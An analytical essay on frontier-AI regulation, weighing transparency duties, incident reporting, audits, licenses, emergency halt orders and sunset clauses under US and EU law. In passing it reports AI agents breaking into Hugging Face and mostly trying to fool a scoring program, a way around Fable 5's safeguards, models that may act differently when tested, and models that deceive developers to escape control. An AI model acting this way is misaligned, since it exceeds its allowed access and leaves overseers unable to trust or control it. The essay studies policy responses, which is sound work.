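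The institutions must therefore get as thorough a scientific assessment as circumstances allow before they make the political choice of how much risk to accept. They may reject their advisers' conclusions if they give scientific reasons of comparable quality. The measure must also be proportionate, so a heavy restriction is harder to justify if a lighter one would work as well.

*Pfizer* requires more evidence than *Beach* but less than the manufacturers wanted in *Ethyl*. It also shows that precaution can support a ban as well as a reporting duty. However, society lost little from the ban, since farmers could raise animals without the antibiotic. A ban on advanced AI models would require people to give up much more, which would count against it in a proportionality review.

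### Three duties on the evidence of 2024 and 2026

The table lists predictions of how courts might rule on three duties. The transparency duty requires a company to publish its safety methods and test results. The license requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. The ban forbids the release of models above a compute threshold. No court has decided any of these cases. For the license and the ban, the rows on intermediate scrutiny apply only if releasing a model counts as speech. The agency rows assume a statute that allows each duty only if there is a "significant risk."

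| Test and date of evidence | Transparency duty | Pre-release license | Ban on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis, 2024 or 2026 | Upheld | Upheld | Upheld |
| Intermediate scrutiny, 2024 | Uncertain | Probably struck down | Almost certainly struck down |
| Intermediate scrutiny, 2026 | Probably upheld | Possible for cyberattacks, doubtful for biology | Probably struck down as too broad |
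| US agency rule, 2024 | Uncertain | Probably struck down | Probably struck down |
| US agency rule, 2026 | Probably upheld | Possible for cyberattacks, uncertain for biology | Probably struck down as too broad |
| EU precaution, 2024 | Probably upheld | Uncertain | Probably struck down |
| EU precaution, 2026 | Upheld | Probably upheld for cyberattacks, uncertain for biology | Doubtful, because lighter measures exist |

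A factual transparency duty would probably survive under *Zauderer* on either year's evidence, but it might fail strict scrutiny even with the evidence from 2026. That evidence would help a state prove that its interest was compelling, but the company could still argue that a confidential report to the government would serve that interest with less compelled speech.

In 2024, a government defending a license that restricted speech would have had to rely mainly on forecasts. In 2026, it could cite Mythos Preview's results and the break-in at Hugging Face. On biological risks, it could also cite Anthropic's CB-1 judgments, but the company challenging the license would respond with the trial of novices by Hong and colleagues. The government could still win, because under *Turner*, Congress may weigh conflicting evidence.

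Better evidence of danger supports a narrow ban more than a broad one. If tests show that one model can take over company networks, a court may accept a ban on releasing that model until its developer fixes the problem. The same tests are a poor reason to ban every model trained with as much compute, including models that could not take over a network when tested.

The dates in the table are less decisive than they seem, because a court can consider evidence that appears after a law passes. In the 1997 *Turner* decision, the justices examined both what Congress had known in 1992 and the evidence the parties had collected since. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California could have tried to defend it in 2026 with tests of models that did not exist when the legislature voted.

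## Which duties are justified before a danger is shown, and which only after?

A duty needs very little evidence of danger to justify it if it would impose little burden should the danger never come, and if it also helps people find out whether the danger is coming. Regulators need a great deal of evidence before imposing a heavy burden that doesn't help people find out.

SB 1047 combined cheap and expensive duties in one bill, so anyone who opposed its ban on risky releases had to oppose its reporting rules too. SB 53 kept the publishing and reporting duties but dropped the ban, the yearly outside audit and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

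### Duties in order of burden

| Duty | What a legislature needs to know first | Cost if the danger never comes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The danger is plausible, and companies know more about it than the public | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | SB 1047, SB 53, New York, Illinois, FRONTIER Act |
| Report incidents | What counts as an incident | Very little | SB 1047, SB 53, New York, Illinois, EU AI Act, FRONTIER Act |
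| Hire an outside auditor | What the auditor should check | Fees, and perhaps false reassurance | SB 1047, Illinois, FRONTIER Act |
| Take reasonable care | What a careful developer could foresee | Legal uncertainty and some excess caution | SB 1047, Senate draft of September 2026 |
| Test before release | How to measure the capability | Testing costs and delay | SB 1047, EU AI Act, SAFE AI Act draft |
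| Get a license | Unreviewed releases are dangerous enough to justify delaying all of them | Delay to every covered model | MONITOR Act |
| Obey an order to halt | A particular model is dangerous | Little, unless officials make a mistake | FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act draft |

#### Publishing and reporting

Under SB 53 a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is only 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A vague framework, such as xAI's bare-bones document, is also easy to follow. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would address both weaknesses. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $30 million for a violation lasting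 30 days.

Reporting incidents burdens developers even less, because a developer that has no incidents has nothing to report. But an incident is hard to define. The state laws generally count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under such a definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the loss of control when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because nobody was hurt. State laws also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, but METR found that the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program.

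The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule covers any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it does harm. When a danger is partly still to come, this is better than a rule that requires harm, because near misses are the best evidence available before a disaster. American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a NASA program since 1976. A broad rule does produce more reports, which take work to review.

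#### Audits

An auditor can check whether a company keeps its own promises as long as those promises are specific enough. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to undergo this kind of audit every year. Judging whether the promises are good enough is harder, because the auditor needs a standard to judge them against, and AI has no settled one. The Act requires that judgment only from the licensed auditors of very large developers.

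Those auditors would be immune from almost all lawsuits, even if a model they had approved caused a catastrophe. But an auditor could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give auditors a reason to report every weakness they see. Developers would still choose their auditors, so the pressure to be lenient that Bullock expects in Illinois would remain.

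Some audits may begin without a new statute. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

#### Reasonable care and liability

A duty of reasonable care becomes stricter as knowledge improves, so on cyberattacks it would require much more in 2026 than in 2024. But nobody knows exactly what the duty requires until a court decides, and a cautious company may hold back a harmless model in the meantime. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a duty of care with a power to block models, and also wanted to override state AI laws.

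The SAFE AI Act draft has a simpler rule that makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Hugging Face would have been an obvious claimant. If models never take such actions, the rule costs companies little beyond insurance.

#### Tests, licenses and halts

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for "systemic risk", its term for these models' large-scale dangers. The tests must include trying to make the models misbehave. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They do not need approval before releasing a model, though the European Commission can later demand that they restrict or withdraw it.

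A legislature can require a test without proof of danger, because a reassuring result is also useful, but the test needs a workable method. By that standard, a required test for hacking ability is easier to defend in 2026 than one for a model's tendency to escape control.

Requiring a license needs more evidence to justify it, because it delays harmless models too. Suppose developers release 20 covered models in a year and one is dangerous. If each license takes two months, licensing causes 40 months of delay in total, 38 of them to harmless models. An order to halt the dangerous model delays only that model, but it works only if officials find the model in time.

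A duty to halt a model when officials order it can be the harshest for a single company but among the least burdensome for society. If the danger never comes and officials make no mistakes, they never use this power, whereas a licensing office reviews every covered model whether or not the danger comes.

Legislators can also make companies prepare for a halt before there is any reason to order one. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Little evidence of danger is needed to justify this requirement, much less than to justify using the switch. Roll Call reports that the bill leaves the decision to use it to the Department of Homeland Security in certain emergencies.

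### What SB 53 produced in its first year

SB 53 was meant to produce evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe its approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. Lawmakers can then base later laws on what they learn from the first one.

By that measure, the law's first year was a modest success at best. Companies published frameworks of uneven quality. New York and Illinois passed similar laws, and Illinois added outside audits. The American Enterprise Institute, which usually favors free markets over regulation, called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The law has probably not imposed large costs, since it won approval from that side and no lawsuit against it has been reported.

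It is harder to show that SB 53 revealed much. The most important public evidence of 2026, on Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in, came from voluntary disclosures and outside investigators. SB 53 may have produced useful confidential reports, since developers send incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the office does not have to publish its yearly summaries of incidents until January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet judge how useful the reports are.

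Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still consider the law a critical first step. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Their optimism warrants slight caution, because one of them has since joined the office that receives those reports and another has joined Anthropic.

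SB 53's first year is therefore better evidence that such duties impose a light burden than that they are informative. That still justifies passing them early, because a law with a light burden is worth having even if we learn only a little from it.

### A law that waits for a finding

A legislature can pass a strict power now and make its use depend on a trigger. The FRONTIER Act's trigger is a finding by the Secretary of Commerce that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". In the July text, the process works as follows:

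1. **Warning.** A licensed auditor who concludes that a model poses such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act on other information.
2. **Provisional order.** On a preliminary determination, the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
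3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
4. **Expiry.** The provisional order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. The Secretary can't issue another on essentially the same facts.
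5. **Final order.** To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
6. **Court.** The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can do so only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

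The Secretary must lift an order once the developer has met the conditions stated in it or the risk has passed. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on March 1 and waits until March 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide by April 10, and the provisional order ends on April 15. A final order issued that day lasts until July 14. Before April 15, courts can consider only constitutional claims in the case. A Secretary who disliked a company could therefore keep its best product off the market for six weeks on a preliminary determination.

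The bill's loose definition of "imminent" makes this worse because it could cover attacks that are years away. The Secretary also does not have to consider the model's benefits when making the finding. If a licensed auditor approved a model because its medical benefits outweighed its risks, the Secretary could still stop it. In her office's announcement of the SAFE AI Act outline, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes that bill's emergency power as one for "a serious and immediate danger". If the final text uses those words, its trigger will be stricter.

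The FRONTIER Act allows narrow orders. The Secretary could block only certain users or uses, or let a model stay available as long as a particular safeguard is working. But the emergency section doesn't require the Secretary to choose the narrowest order that would work.

### The Fable 5 order

The government has already halted one frontier model without such a law. Before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws, according to Bullock.

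In June, after officials learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, the administration issued the export order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

Applying the FRONTIER Act to the facts of this episode supports only part of the claim that the lack of a federal law did harm here. People who want such a law often make that claim.

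The Act might not have prevented the sudden loss of service. If the Secretary had decided there was no time for notice, the provisional order would have taken effect at once. The actual restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so they could have ended before the Secretary had to decide anything at a hearing, and well before any court could have reviewed the evidence.

The Act would have allowed a better-targeted order. An export rule about nationality is an odd remedy for the actual problem, a gap in the model's safeguards. Under the Act, the Secretary could have suspended only the features that the gap exposed, or required Anthropic to check who was using them. The order would also have had to describe any fix that could remove the danger.

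Accountability would have improved the most. Anthropic and Congress would have received the preliminary reasons, and the legal authority would have been clear. The public would have learned less, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders and the reasons for lifting an order, but not provisional orders. Still, an official explanation of why the danger had passed would have given most businesses that lost Fable more information than they received.

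The Act would also have made its own process the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration might avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as keeping American technology away from foreign rivals. The June order took roughly this form.

A law that required testing before release might have prevented the emergency if the testers had found the gap. They might have missed it, because people often find ways around safeguards only after a model is widely used.

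The episode therefore shows the harm of lacking fair procedures more clearly than the harm of lacking power. The government had the power to stop the model within hours, but it lacked a process for deciding whether to do so, how narrowly, and on what evidence.

### Licenses and limits on growth

Two proposals from early December 2026 would have the government act before an emergency. One of them, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, the Act should be compared with the White House's improvised approvals in 2026 rather than with a free market, and a license with published criteria could burden developers less than those approvals do.

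The case for licensing also depends on the threat. Evaluators can measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and several models have shown this ability. The evidence on biological weapons is still disputed, and officials would often have to approve or reject a model without a reliable test. A licensing requirement that covered only hacking ability would therefore have a much better basis than a general one.

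The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent organizations instead. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called truly independent monitors inside the companies "one of the most promising suggestions" and argued that a law should require them everywhere.

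According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft is also the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly, by letting CAISI require companies to set and keep limits on capability growth. CAISI could also require limits on what goes into developing the models and a certain level of human oversight.

A limit on growth needs more evidence than any duty in the table, because it would delay the benefits of every later model even if rapid growth turned out to be harmless. Capability growth is also hard to measure, and Khan found no accepted measure of AI speeding up its own development. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it would restrict growth less as training methods became more efficient. If a company may triple its training compute each year and its methods also become twice as efficient each year, its effective compute grows sixfold annually.

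The evidence that AI is speeding up research to a dangerous degree is disputed, so it justifies preparing a limit but not yet imposing a fixed one. A company could report each quarter how much of its research AI does and how fast its models are improving, and CAISI could impose a limit only if those figures passed a level set beforehand. CAISI could start this way if the draft lets it decide when to use its power.

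None of these bills had passed by early December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Targeted News Service reports that it was released on December 2 and that Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. The original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance. Jay Obernolte, who led that bill, has not formally supported Representative Trahan's revised version, which drops the original's override of stronger state laws. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

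### What if the trigger fires too late?

A power that depends on a finding is useful only if someone makes the finding in time. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to realize that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. During that time, even a Secretary willing to act immediately could not have ordered the right company to stop, because nobody knew which company was responsible.

For open models, duties have to be triggered before the weights are published. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but it could not remove copies from strangers' computers. Developers could publish their safety report on the same day as the model, and only very large developers would need ongoing assessment by a licensed auditor. A smaller company could therefore publish a dangerous model before anyone outside the company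 had examined it.

The official in charge may also hesitate. An auditor must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, but the Secretary does not have to act on it. An automatic trigger would avoid this. For example, once a model takes over a defended company network in a government test, a statute could require its developer to restrict access until defenders have had 90 days to prepare. But a test can become outdated, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. So an automatic rule is best for a delay that officials can cancel, while a long ban should require a person's judgment.

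The invented figures from the earlier decision model show how much timing matters. A strict licensing law costs $2 billion and saves $10 billion if the danger comes. Suppose a trigger law costs $0.1 billion to maintain, and an order to halt costs another $2 billion. If the danger comes, an order issued in time saves the same $10 billion, but if nobody notices in time, there is no order and no saving. If the danger never comes, officials still issue a mistaken order 10% of the time.

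| Policy | Danger has a 10% chance | 20% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Loses $1 billion | Breaks even | Gains $2 billion |
| Trigger that works in time in half of cases | Gains $0.12 billion | Gains $0.54 billion | Gains $1.38 billion |
| Trigger that works in time in a tenth of cases | Loses $0.2 billion | Loses $0.1 billion | Gains $0.1 billion |

A trigger that works half the time is the best choice until the chance of danger reaches about 29%. One that works a tenth of the time is never the best choice, because having neither law is better when the chance of danger is below 20%, and the license is better when it is above 20%.

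Testing, incident reports and whistleblower protection all make a trigger more likely to work in time, which is another reason to adopt them before a danger is shown. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Secretary's power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a dangerous model but would have few new ways of finding one. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem.

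Requiring court approval can also delay a trigger. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require the government to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Requiring court approval would protect developers from a repeat of June 2026, but Anthropic is one of the developers that would benefit. A compromise would let the Secretary act first and require a judge to review the evidence within a week or two, instead of after six weeks.

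### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This can limit the damage from a badly designed early rule. In the earlier decision model, justifying the strict law required a 20% chance of danger without a sunset clause and 8% with one.

That calculation assumes that legislators let bad laws expire and renew good ones, which they do not reliably do. Congress made most of the Patriot Act's expiring surveillance powers permanent in 2006. It let the federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, after ten years. Neither decision depended only on how well the law had worked. An AI law could also expire just as models became more dangerous, because Congress was busy. Companies might put off expensive safety work in the hope that the law would expire.

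Sunset clauses are therefore best for powers that would do the most harm if they lasted too long. The 90-day limit on the FRONTIER Act's final orders is a good example, since the Secretary has to justify each renewal with current facts. Sunsets matter less for reporting duties, which do little harm if they outlive their purpose.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have let its override of state laws expire after three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. If Congress then did nothing, the states would have regained their powers. But three years is a long time in AI development, and until then the states would have been unable to correct a federal mistake. The SAFE AI Act uses a simpler safeguard by letting states adopt stronger protections from the start.

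Scheduled reviews avoid the risk that a law disappears by accident. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly review of its rules for safety frameworks and a yearly report to Congress on whether the licensed auditors are independent. A review is useful only if the reviewer has new evidence and someone can act on the result. When California's legislature receives the first yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions, it will have to decide whether a year of reports justifies changing those definitions.
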